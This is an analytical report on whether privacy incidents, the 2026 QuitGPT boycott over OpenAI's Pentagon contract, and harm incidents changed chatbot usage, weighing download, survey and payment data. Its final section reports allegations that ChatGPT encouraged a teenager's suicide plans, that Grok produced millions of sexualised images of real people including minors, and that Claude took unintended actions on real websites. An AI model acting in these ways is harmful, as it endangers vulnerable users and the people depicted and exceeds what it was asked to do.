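### DeepSeek after the exposed database

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model, and within days its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. At the end of the month, security researchers reported that the company had left a database containing users' chat histories and secret access keys open on the internet. Italy blocked the app, South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months, and Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices.

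A simple before-and-after comparison of DeepSeek's downloads is useless because the database story broke just as they peaked, and they would probably have fallen anyway as the novelty wore off. In Italy and South Korea, the restrictions also made the app less available, as Italy's ban had done with ChatGPT.

There is some evidence that people kept joining DeepSeek. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 chatbot users in late 2025, mostly through technology forums. In their main sample of 237, about a quarter had used DeepSeek in the previous six months. Of the 41 who answered detailed questions about it, 53.7 percent had started using it less than six months earlier, well after the database story. The 41 rated it about as highly as ChatGPT and Claude users rated those services.

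This is weak evidence that the controversy did no harm. The 53.7 percent is 22 people, who were more technically minded than most users. More importantly, the researchers asked only about chatbots used in the past six months, so the results left out anyone who had quit DeepSeek in February 2025 over the database. One man interviewed by Cao and colleagues avoided Grok entirely because of articles saying that it sold users' information, but he used DeepSeek several times a day, more than any other chatbot.

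Sensor Tower's 2026 figures on DeepSeek's popularity seem inconsistent. Huang writes that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek together accounted for nearly 90 percent of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in the first quarter. But The American Bazaar, citing Sensor Tower's annual report, reports that DeepSeek's market share was below 5 percent at the end of May, behind Claude's 10.3 percent.

The two figures measure different things. The market shares appear to be shares of monthly users, because ChatGPT's 1.1 billion users at 46 percent, Gemini's 662 million at 27.7 percent and Claude's 245 million at 10.3 percent each imply a total of about 2.4 billion. That total counts a person once for every chatbot they use. With that total, a share below 5 percent means that DeepSeek had fewer than about 120 million monthly users.

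A service with fewer users can still take up more app time. In an invented example, 100 million people each spend 150 minutes a month in DeepSeek's app, for a total of 15 billion minutes. Claude has 150 million users, but half use only a web browser and the rest each spend 120 minutes a month in the app, for a total of 9 billion. The figures are also from different dates, and Claude grew quickly between them. DeepSeek's own share may also have been small, since ChatGPT and Gemini could account for almost all of the joint share of nearly 90 percent.

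Audience size is the better measure of whether people stayed, but it needs an earlier figure to compare against. Neither figure compares DeepSeek's audience in 2026 with its audience before the database story, so they show only that it still had a sizeable following more than a year later.

### How much privacy counts when people choose a chatbot

Users give other things priority over privacy, at least when researchers ask without mentioning it. In the interviews by Cao and colleagues, 14 of 21 people had chosen a chatbot partly because it was popular, 12 because it suited their needs and seven because of its price. Seven people raised privacy or security unprompted. Twelve kept using a chatbot mainly because of the quality of its output, while three had cut back on a chatbot or dropped it because they were unsure what happened to their data.

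These 21 people weren't a random sample, since all were paid participants on a research website and most used a chatbot every day. Even in a random sample of 21, three people would be consistent with anything from about 3 to 36 percent of all users. One of the six researchers works at Google, which makes Gemini, though the findings don't obviously favour any company.

Ten of the 14 people who cared about popularity took it as a sign that a service was safe. One reasoned that if he had a problem with ChatGPT, everybody else would have it too. This may help explain why incidents seem to do little damage to the largest services, since people who judge safety this way have no reason to change their minds as long as a service still looks popular. Small companies don't have this advantage, and two participants avoided little-known chatbots because they didn't trust them with data.

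In the survey by Awan and colleagues, respondents rated nine possible reasons for choosing a chatbot, including answer quality, speed, design and content policy. Privacy was not on the list, so the ratings can't show that it is unimportant. An open question about the most frustrating limitation of chatbots gives better evidence. Of 170 answers, 38 concerned invented facts and 26 concerned censorship. Privacy was not among the ten most common themes, the tenth of which had five mentions. But people asked about a product's limitations may think of what it does badly rather than what the company does with their data.

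The respondents could easily have left a service they distrusted. Of the 170 who gave complete answers, 82.4 percent used at least two chatbots, and 11 of the 14 people who had made Claude their main chatbot had switched from ChatGPT. Respondents may also have divided their questions among chatbots according to how much they trusted each company, but the survey didn't cover that.

### Which privacy controls people value

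Some users most want control over their data when they talk about their feelings. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, examined 87 chatbot apps and identified nine kinds of privacy or security control. They also recruited 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each person imagined a new chatbot with one of the controls and rated how that control would change their willingness to use the chatbot and their sense of protection. They did this for four of the nine controls.

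The table compares four of the controls. An odds ratio of 0.31 means that the odds of a higher rating were 31 percent of those for deleting a conversation, the researchers' benchmark. The last column shows how many of the people who saw each control had already used it in emotional conversations.

| Control | Willingness to use: odds ratio | Sense of protection: odds ratio | Had used it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
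| Delete a conversation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 46% |
| Delete the account and all data | 1.07 | 1.11 | 25% |
| Opt out of training | 0.31 | 0.25 | 14% |
| Process chats only on the user's device | 0.25 | 0.35 | 4% |

The low ratios compare a training opt-out with deletion, so they don't show that the opt-out puts people off compared with having no control at all. The written answers suggest why the opt-out did poorly. Some participants didn't understand how training works, and the option reminded others that the company might use their conversations. Participants also doubted the switch would work, and about one in six thought no control could really protect them.

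OpenAI and Anthropic can answer criticism of training by pointing to the opt-out, but of the nine controls in the study, it made people feel least protected. Deletion reassured people most, and the court order in the New York Times case temporarily kept deletions from taking effect. If these stated preferences are a guide, the order should have troubled users more than the training default did. However, the scenarios were hypothetical, and the researchers recruited only people who already confided in chatbots, which left out those who had stopped because of privacy worries.

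People also seem to think about privacy mainly when something prompts them to. Nezhad and colleagues asked ten computer science students to use an imitation of ChatGPT for tasks such as writing emails and summarising documents that contained personal details such as names and addresses. In the first session, the students focused on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy. In the second, a panel offered to remove or disguise personal details whenever the students tried to send them. The students then protected more of the information, sometimes by hand. The sample was tiny and the details were not their own, but the result fits the reaction to WhatsApp's pop-up.

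### Staying but saying less

Several people in the interviews and Reddit posts partly withdrew from chatbots, most clearly the woman who stopped signing in to ChatGPT. About half of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed felt uneasy using chatbots for sensitive purposes, such as legal problems, confidential work or unpublished scripts. Some of the Reddit users whom Ali and colleagues call cautious removed names from their prompts, and one had written a program to do it. Others opted out of having their chats used for training, deleted their chats or ran open models on their own computers.

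Suppose 1,000 people subscribe to a chatbot when it has a privacy incident. Twenty cancel, and another 150 keep paying but stop mentioning their health, money or relationships. The incident changed the behaviour of 170 people, but 150 of them count as retained, so churn rises by 2 percentage points and weekly users fall by 20. A person who stops signing in might even raise the user count, if the company counts their phone and laptop as separate users.

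Time spent is a better measure, but it doesn't show whether people have changed what they talk about. According to Huang, people spend about 215 minutes a month on ChatGPT. Someone who replaces half an hour of questions about a divorce with half an hour of questions about cooking has the same total. To detect the change, a company would have to use records that outside analysts don't have, either to compare the topics the same users discuss over time or to track how many switch off memory, delete chats or opt out of training.

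Partial withdrawal can also make a later departure easier. In the earlier example, a subscriber stayed after an incident because ChatGPT was still worth $31 a month to them, including $4 for its memory, against $28 for Claude. If they then turn off memory and stop confiding in ChatGPT, its value to them falls to $27, which gives them a reason to switch. They may not act on it until the next bill or model release, when nobody would connect the cancellation with the privacy incident.

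It is unclear how common this is, but the number of people who confide in chatbots suggests that it is far from universal. Kwesi and colleagues cite figures showing that hundreds of millions of ChatGPT's weekly users ask about health and wellness, and OpenAI launched a dedicated service, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. But in a growing market, such totals can stay high even if existing users stop confiding, because new users who confide freely can replace them.

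## The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT over the Pentagon contract

In late February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the American military, and many Americans responded by deleting ChatGPT. They objected to what the government might do with the technology, above all mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and to OpenAI's ties to President Trump. The boycott did not follow a data leak or any harm caused by the chatbot. It is the best-documented consumer backlash against an AI company. Uninstalls stayed high for weeks and Anthropic gained customers, but Anthropic had been growing quickly before the deal, and OpenAI's totals kept rising.

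### From a political donation to a military contract

The QuitGPT campaign started in January 2026, before the Pentagon contract existed. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, activists launched it after public records showed that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump. The activists then added OpenAI's work for federal agencies to their complaints. Euronews (2026) reports that they recommended switching to Gemini, Claude, or small AI services such as Confer and Lumo, which they considered more private, and advised against Grok.

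The Pentagon dispute gave the campaign a much larger audience. On Friday 27 February, Anthropic lost its Pentagon work because it refused to let the military use Claude for "all lawful purposes". That evening OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that OpenAI would take over, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026). The US-Israeli war on Iran began the same night. Fortune (2026) valued the contract at up to $200 million. The government also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for Chinese companies, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*.

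OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted the next day, said the deal had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work. OpenAI ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The models would run only in the cloud, under safety systems OpenAI controlled. But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused. It barred the models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy required human control. It also barred only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. These limits could not reassure people who thought the law itself was too weak.

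On 2 March OpenAI published extra contract language that prohibited deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Altman told staff that the original announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Nolan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the new wording but not yet formally signed it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the change significantly improved the surveillance terms but did not address autonomous weapons.

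OpenAI therefore made concessions within three days, under pressure from its employees as well as its customers. Many employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI research scientist, wrote publicly that he did not think the deal was worth it. Nothing published separates the effect of lost users from that of unhappy staff.

### The first weekend

Lee (2026) estimated in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, a blog post for the market-data firm Sensor Tower, that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent on Saturday 28 February from the day before. One-star reviews rose 775 percent. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store the same day.

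Usage fell much less. The number of Americans using ChatGPT's app dropped 13 percent on the Saturday and another 5 percent on the Sunday, yet it was only 2 percent lower than a week earlier. These figures are consistent if people normally use ChatGPT less at weekends, when offices and schools are closed. If 1,000 people used the app on Friday, about 827 would have used it on Sunday, compared with perhaps 843 on an ordinary Sunday, so the protest would account for 16 of the 173 lost users. Lee dates the earlier week by a Monday, 23 February, so the comparison may not match the same days exactly. The same doubt applies to a reported 17 percent fall in visits to ChatGPT's website, because a Sunday would have fewer visits than almost any Monday.

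The fall in downloads is also smaller than it looks. American downloads of ChatGPT fell 13 percent on the Saturday, which Lee linked directly to the Pentagon deal, but they had risen 14 percent on the Friday, perhaps because the dispute put AI in the headlines. Saturday's fall took them back to about Thursday's level (1.14 × 0.87 = 0.99), and by Sunday they were about 6 percent below it. Claude's downloads rose 37 percent on the Friday and 51 percent on the Saturday, so they roughly doubled in two days. OpenAI announced its deal late on the Friday, so Claude's rise that day was mainly a response to Anthropic's refusal and punishment.

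Claude's gains also give a rough upper limit on how many people moved from ChatGPT that weekend. Claude's daily users in the United States grew 12, 5 and 8 percent on the three days, or 27 percent in all. Apptopia, another market-data firm, put Claude at 4 percent of daily users of AI apps in the United States and ChatGPT at 42 percent, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. If those shares roughly describe the days before the deal, Claude's extra users equalled about 2.6 percent of ChatGPT's daily users. Fewer people than that must have left ChatGPT for Claude, since some of the newcomers had never used ChatGPT and others kept both apps.

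### What the uninstall figures can count

Several news reports misread one number in the Sensor Tower post, which said that ChatGPT had "only averaged a 9% DoD uninstall rate" over the previous 30 days. DoD means day over day, so the figure is an average of daily changes in the number of uninstalls. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reported this as the app's "typical" uninstall rate, which sounds as if 9 percent of users delete ChatGPT every day, a rate that would remove 94 percent of them within a month.

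The 9 percent figure is misleading even as an average change. Growth of 9 percent every day would multiply uninstalls by 13 in a month, but daily changes can average 9 percent when uninstalls only fluctuate and don't grow overall. For example, if uninstalls alternate between 10,000 and 15,000 a day, they rise by 50 percent and then fall by 33 percent, for an average change of about 8 percent.

Sensor Tower's post didn't include the number of uninstalls on a normal day, so the 295 percent can't be turned into a number of people. The table shows what it would mean for three invented daily totals.

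| Uninstalls on Friday | Uninstalls on Saturday | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 39,500 | 29,500 |
| 50,000 | 197,500 | 147,500 |
| 200,000 | 790,000 | 590,000 |

All three rows would have produced the same headline. The largest increase would be a serious loss for one day, and the smallest would be trivial for an app of ChatGPT's size. The data firm Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT had 250.5 million daily users worldwide on 2 March, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*.

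The published percentages are also based on different comparisons. Futurism reports Sensor Tower's later figures, which compare March and April with the same months of 2025. QuitGPT's organisers give a higher number in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information safely.

| Period | Increase in uninstalls | Compared with | Source |
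| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 February | 295% | The day before | Lee |
| 28 February to 3 March | 200% | Average of the previous 30 days | Lee |
| 9 to 15 March | About 200% | The app's average | Huang |
| March | 413% | March 2025 | Futurism |
| April | 132% | April 2025 | Futurism |
| "Right after" the deal | Almost 600% | Not stated | *Raving Against the Machine* |

Year-over-year increases in uninstalls partly reflect growth in the number of phones with ChatGPT. If that number doubled between 2025 and 2026, uninstalls would have doubled even without a protest. March's uninstalls would still have been more than two and a half times what growth alone would produce, but April's would have been only about 16 percent above that level. If March and April 2025 had similar numbers of uninstalls, April 2026 had fewer than half as many as March. The wave of uninstalls was large, and most of it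 had passed by the end of April.

Uninstalls peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March, a week after OpenAI had amended the contract, so the amendment did not end the protest quickly. Huang reports that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March, and that ChatGPT has led every day since, though by a smaller margin than before. People may have added Claude in the first week, used both apps for a while, and deleted ChatGPT once they were satisfied with Claude. Those who deleted ChatGPT in mid-March may also have been a different group who heard about the boycott later.

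### How many people joined the boycott

QuitGPT's own totals grew much faster than anything in the usage data. The organisers counted about 17,000 pledges on their website early in the campaign, according to TechRadar. The New Arab's *AI, ethics, and global conflict* (2026) reports 700,000 pledges to cancel in February. The total was 2.5 million in early March, and The New Arab reports more than four million signatures by late April.

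The campaign's totals are self-reported and include more than cancellations. The 2.5 million included people who had cancelled, people who had promised to stop using ChatGPT and people who had shared the boycott on social media, according to FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Someone who shared a post but had never used ChatGPT would count. By June the campaign said its total of four million came from website signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data", according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. The app data could include uninstalls by people who had never heard of the campaign, and one person could appear in all three categories. A cumulative total also doesn't fall when people go back to ChatGPT.

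The organisers gave a far lower estimate, telling Psst.org that they had directly caused over 200,000 cancellations, although the introduction to the same interview says that more than four million people cancelled. Psst.org did not verify either number. OpenAI had more than 50 million individual subscribers in February, so 200,000 is about 0.4 percent of them. In the card records described earlier, 3.3 percent of established OpenAI subscribers leave each month. At that rate, about 1.65 million would cancel every month without a boycott.

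The organisers also said the cancellations had cut OpenAI's value by $1.5 billion. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscribers pay $48 million a year, so the claim is true only if each dollar of lost annual revenue took about $31 off the company's value. Investors may put that value on lost revenue at a fast-growing company, but only if they think the loss is permanent.

Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* supposes that 10 million people leave, more than anyone had counted, and that 5 percent of them were paying $20 a month. OpenAI would then lose $10 million a month, which over a year is about 0.4 percent of the roughly $30 billion it was aiming to earn in 2026. The 5 percent could be too low, because people angry enough to quit over a military contract may be heavier users than average. If all 2.5 million people in the campaign's March total had been paying $20 a month and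 had cancelled for a year, the loss would have been $600 million, or 2 percent of the target. That is close to the most the boycott could have cost on the campaign's own figures at the time, and the true loss was probably a small fraction of it.

### Surveys, card payments and receipts after March

ChatGPT's churned-user share reportedly rose from 12.7 percent in January to 14.5 percent in April. If this is the share of one month's users who did not return the next month, about 18 more of every 1,000 users left in April than in January. That would be a meaningful change, but other things besides the Pentagon deal also changed between January and April. Firms also define churn differently. Apptopia put ChatGPT's churn at 25 percent at around the same time, the lowest of any major chatbot, and Claude's at 36 percent.

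The research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed representative samples of American adults three times in the weeks after the deal, asking which AI services they had used in the past week.

| Dates of survey | Adults asked | Used Claude in the past week | 90% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3–5 March | 2,021 | 3.0% | 2.4–3.6% |
| 13–15 March | 2,028 | 4.4% | 3.7–5.2% |
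| 3–5 April | 1,020 | 4.3% | 3.4–5.4% |

These surveys do not rely on app data, so they help confirm that more people were using Claude, whether on a phone or in a browser. But the evidence is fragile, because only about 50 to 90 people in each survey used Claude and the upward trend was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0448, one-sided). It would not have been significant if Epoch AI had corrected for testing ten services. The first survey also took place after the deal, so it may already include people who had switched, and the rise since February could be larger than the table shows. The test could detect only upward trends, so it can't show whether ChatGPT's use fell. Claude kept its gain into April, which is a better sign than one weekend of downloads, but a month is a short time.

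Payment data cover a longer period. Indagari, which analyses card transactions, studied about 28 million American consumers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* reports that record numbers of these consumers began paying for Claude between January and February, and that a record number of former subscribers returned in February. Indagari later found that Claude's paying consumers and revenue had grown by about 75 percent from January to mid-May, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). The gains continued after a spike in sign-ups in March.

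Other counts show larger increases over similar periods. Anthropic said in March that its paid subscriptions had more than doubled that year, and in the card study by Egan and colleagues the number of people paying Anthropic tripled between January and April. Indagari's figures include payments for API tokens, which developers buy to use the model in their own software, and each panel covers different cardholders. None of these totals shows how many new customers had left ChatGPT.

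*ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*, from the data firm YipitData, used emailed receipts to follow Americans who were paying for ChatGPT on 31 December 2025 and checked again on 30 June 2026. Of the 2,439 who were also paying for Claude in December, 24.7 percent were paying only for Claude six months later, 5.0 percent only for ChatGPT, 67.5 percent for both, and 2.8 percent for neither.

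When people with both subscriptions canceled one, they dropped ChatGPT about five times as often as Claude. This fits a boycott, but YipitData makes no claim about the cause, and there are no figures for the same kind of customer in the previous six months. These people were paying for Claude before the dispute began, so they may have preferred it already, and many could have decided which to keep based only on which was better for coding.

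They were also a small group. YipitData's panel had 40,857 people who paid only for ChatGPT in December, and adding the 2,439 with both subscriptions lowers retention only from 80.4 to 80.0 percent. If established customers leave at the usual 3.3 percent a month, about 82 percent stay for six months, so the panel lost only slightly more subscribers than normal turnover would produce. The true loss may have been larger, because YipitData says it may have missed some cancellations made directly with OpenAI. Even so, a boycott that drove away a large share of paying customers should have clearly lowered the panel's retention.

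### What else was drawing people to Claude

Claude was climbing the US App Store rankings before the Pentagon deal. It ranked 124th on 28 January, according to Lee, and 42nd before Anthropic released its Super Bowl advertisements. By 22 February it was just over 20 places from the top. Most of its rise in rank therefore came before the weekend of the deal, although climbing the last 20 places takes many more downloads than climbing from 124th to 42nd.

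The Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI for bringing advertising to ChatGPT, are one likely reason. Apptopia estimated that they raised Claude's daily users by 11 percent. Huang reports that Anthropic spent almost 13 times as much on advertising in the first quarter as it had a year earlier, and OpenAI at least nine times as much. Increases that large would bring in customers even without a political dispute.

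Advertising inside ChatGPT is another possible explanation for the uninstalls, since it gave free users a reason to leave. *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, by the research firm Forrester, found that 83 percent of 409 users of AI answer tools would keep using free versions with ads. The rest might leave, though the survey measured only stated intentions. The timing suggests that ads were not the main cause. Uninstalls had already fallen a long way by April, yet ChatGPT showed more than seven times as many ads in May as in March. If ads had caused the spike, uninstalls should have kept rising.

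Claude also improved as a product. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* credits paid features, including the programming tool Claude Code, the office assistant Claude Cowork and a feature that lets Claude operate a computer by itself. Claude 4.6 came out in February, and in March Anthropic temporarily doubled off-peak usage limits. These changes appealed most to people willing to pay, so they could explain much of the growth in the card data but little of the rush of free downloads.

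Anthropic had also recently released a tool for importing memories from other chatbots. It made switching easier for both angry users and those who were just curious, so the tool and the dispute may have amplified each other's effects, as Lyft's expansion and the Uber boycott may have done.

The timing of subscriptions is the best clue to which of these causes mattered most. EMARKETER reports that new Claude subscribers increased most steeply from late January through February. OpenAI announced its deal on the evening of 27 February, so the deal can explain almost none of that rise. Anthropic's own dispute with the Pentagon was already in the news in February and could explain some of it, along with the advertisements and the new model. The deal probably mainly affected uninstalls and the March spike in sign-ups.

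Gemini's American downloads rose 9 percent over the two days in which Claude's doubled, so the rush to Claude was not just general interest in AI. Gemini is an imperfect comparison, though. Google had no part in the dispute, but QuitGPT recommended Gemini too, so some of Gemini's growth could also have come from the boycott.

### A lasting shift or a brief spike

Claude's market position may reflect a lasting change in how customers choose. Its share of the American audience on apps and the web rose from 4.4 percent to nearly 14 percent in the year to May, according to Huang, and ChatGPT's worldwide share fell below half for the first time in March. Huang also writes that many people who uninstalled ChatGPT appeared to switch to Claude. Sensor Tower (2026) estimates that Claude's monthly mobile revenue per American user grew from under $0.50 in September 2025 to $2.76 in May 2026, although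 new products, as well as loyalty, could explain the increase.

However, ChatGPT's share had been falling for other reasons. Apptopia's figures show it dropping from 57 to 42 percent of American daily users in six months, mostly before the deal. Gemini gained 12 points and Claude 2.5, so most of the lost share went to a company that had taken no stand against the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) was already describing the trend on 5 February, and noted that one in five AI users had several apps.

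The best test of whether people chose Claude for its values would be whether those who joined in March stayed longer than other new customers. If the protest brought in committed supporters, their six-month retention should be clearly above Anthropic's usual 40 percent. If it mostly brought in people caught up in the news, retention should be lower. The Next Web reported that, as of June, ChatGPT kept new sign-ups better than Claude did, though the gap was closing. This is weak evidence against Claude's new customers being especially loyal, because the figure combines people who joined over the dispute with everyone else.

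Political motives can also push customers in both directions. EMARKETER cites an Ipsos poll in which 56 percent of American consumers said they would be less likely to buy from a brand that took a political stance they disagreed with. Anthropic's refusal was such a stance for the administration's supporters, and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company". Some customers probably avoided Claude for that reason, but Claude's overall growth suggests that the refusal attracted far more people than it repelled.

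The case for a brief spike rests on OpenAI's own growth. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly app users in May, less than three months after the deal. On 2 December OpenAI announced more than 100 million paying users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). That total includes businesses, while the 50 million reported in February covered only individual subscribers, so the two figures don't show that the number doubled. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* gives the February number of paying business users, which allows a closer comparison.

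| | February 2026 | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly users | Over 900 million | About 1.2 billion |
| Individual subscribers | Over 50 million | Not published separately |
| Paying business users | Over 9 million | Not published separately |
| All paying users | About 59 million | Over 100 million |

On that basis, paying users grew by about 70 percent in nine months, which is far too much growth to be consistent with a lasting mass departure. A loss of 200,000 subscribers would not be noticeable in growth that large. The count may also include education accounts, but OpenAI has not said whether it does.

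More subscribers may not bring OpenAI much more revenue, because the company has introduced a cheaper plan. According to Futurism, OpenAI forecast in the spring that by the end of 2026 it would have 112 million subscribers to ChatGPT Go at $8 a month, while subscribers to the $20 Plus plan would fall by about 80 percent, to 9 million. That implies about 45 million Plus subscribers beforehand, paying $900 million a month. Under the forecast, the number of subscribers would grow by a factor of 2.7, but their monthly payments would grow by only a fifth, to about $1.08 billion. A customer who moved from Plus to Go after the Pentagon deal would count as retained, although OpenAI would have lost 60 percent of the revenue from that customer.

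OpenAI had trouble with revenue in 2026, but press reports suggest causes other than the boycott. In April the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had missed several monthly sales targets and was struggling with subscriber defections. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays the newspaper's explanation that Anthropic had gained ground in coding and with large businesses. The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets* adds that ChatGPT's growth had slowed towards the end of 2025, before QuitGPT existed.

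The second slowdown came in the autumn. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's plan. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a report that attributed the slowdown at least partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI responded that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. A 20 percent shortfall implies a plan of around $62.5 billion, a gap of about $12.5 billion. The 200,000 cancellations that QuitGPT claims would account for $48 million of that gap, or about 0.4 percent, even if none of those subscribers had come back.

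## Harm incidents at ChatGPT, Grok and Claude

Families have sued OpenAI over suicides in which ChatGPT allegedly played a part, people used Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexual images, and Anthropic has disclosed that Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Published data show no mass departure of users after any of these events, and Grok gained users during its scandal, but most of the data are too coarse to reveal a moderate loss.

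### The suicide lawsuits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his plans, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from the family's side. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls it the first such case against OpenAI, although the companion-chatbot company Character.AI already faced a similar one. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

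Many more cases followed, and by 1 December 2026 OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The eight state attorneys general had filed their suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the states' accusations resemble those that Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media.

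The many lawsuits make it hard to choose a date for a before-and-after comparison. The Raine case is the best candidate because it came first and OpenAI announced user numbers shortly before and after it. Willison (2025) quotes the first two figures below from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. The others come from Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025), OpenAI, and IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

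| Date | Weekly users | Average monthly gain since the previous figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | |
| Early August 2025 | 700 million | 48 million |
| Early October 2025 | Over 800 million | 48 million |
| Late February 2026 | Over 900 million | 21 million |
| Early November 2026 | 1.2 billion | 37 million |

ChatGPT grew as fast in the two months around the Raine lawsuit as in the four months before, so the case had no visible immediate effect, but this is a weak test. If 1 percent of ChatGPT's 700 million users had left over the case, OpenAI would have lost 7 million people. It was gaining about 1.6 million users a day, enough to replace them in less than five days. User figures rounded to the nearest hundred million can't show a loss of that size, or one several times larger. Many users also live in countries where the press probably gave an American lawsuit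 little attention.

Growth then slowed by more than half between October and February. Bloomberg, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The company announced a billion only on 31 July 2026, and that number included people who used its other products, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The American press blamed competition for the delay. The shortfall doesn't measure how many users OpenAI lost because of the lawsuits, since the target wasn't an estimate of how many it would have had without them.

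Between July and October 2025, the time each daily US user spent in the ChatGPT app fell by 22.5 percent, and the number of times they opened it fell by 20.7 percent, according to Apptopia estimates in TechCrunch's *ChatGPT's mobile app is seeing slowing download growth and daily use*. Churn also fell, meaning fewer people were abandoning the app. This pattern could reflect users partly withdrawing after a frightening news story, but there are other explanations. In August OpenAI launched GPT-5, which many users found less personable than its predecessor, and in September Google's new image generator drew many people to Gemini.

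Later figures also point to competition. ChatGPT's share of monthly chatbot users worldwide fell by three percentage points between August and November, according to Sensor Tower estimates in BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT’s user growth has slowed*, while Gemini's share had been rising since May. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a brief from March, reports that ChatGPT had lost daily users for four straight months in the United States and three worldwide. If the lawsuits had been the main cause, the loss should have been concentrated in the United States. OpenAI's weekly total could still have risen in those months if more people opened ChatGPT at least once a week but fewer opened it each day.

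OpenAI's other growth figures are just as hard to interpret. In February 2026 it said that January and February were on track to be its best months ever for new subscribers, but that doesn't account for people who cancelled. On 2 November, less than three weeks after the states sued, it announced 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to IT之家. However, on 1 October it had begun releasing Dots, a system of AI agents in ChatGPT, which could have brought in far more people than the lawsuits drove away.

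### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, began asking Grok to undress real people in photographs, and Grok's account there posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that it shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives a total of about 3 million images between 29 December and 9 January, including 23,000 that probably showed minors. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. X stopped Grok's account from producing such images, but the separate chatbot still made them in February, according to Reuters' *Musk's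 AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026).

Grok's daily downloads nearly doubled during the scandal, from about 500,000 in late December to nearly a million in early January, according to Apptopia estimates reported in Kantrowitz's *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026). Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* (2026) ranks Grok among the ten most downloaded apps in Apple's App Store that month, for the first time. Grok's share of Americans who used a chatbot app each day rose from 12.0 percent in December to 15.2 percent in January, about three times its usual 2025 gain of roughly one percentage point a month.

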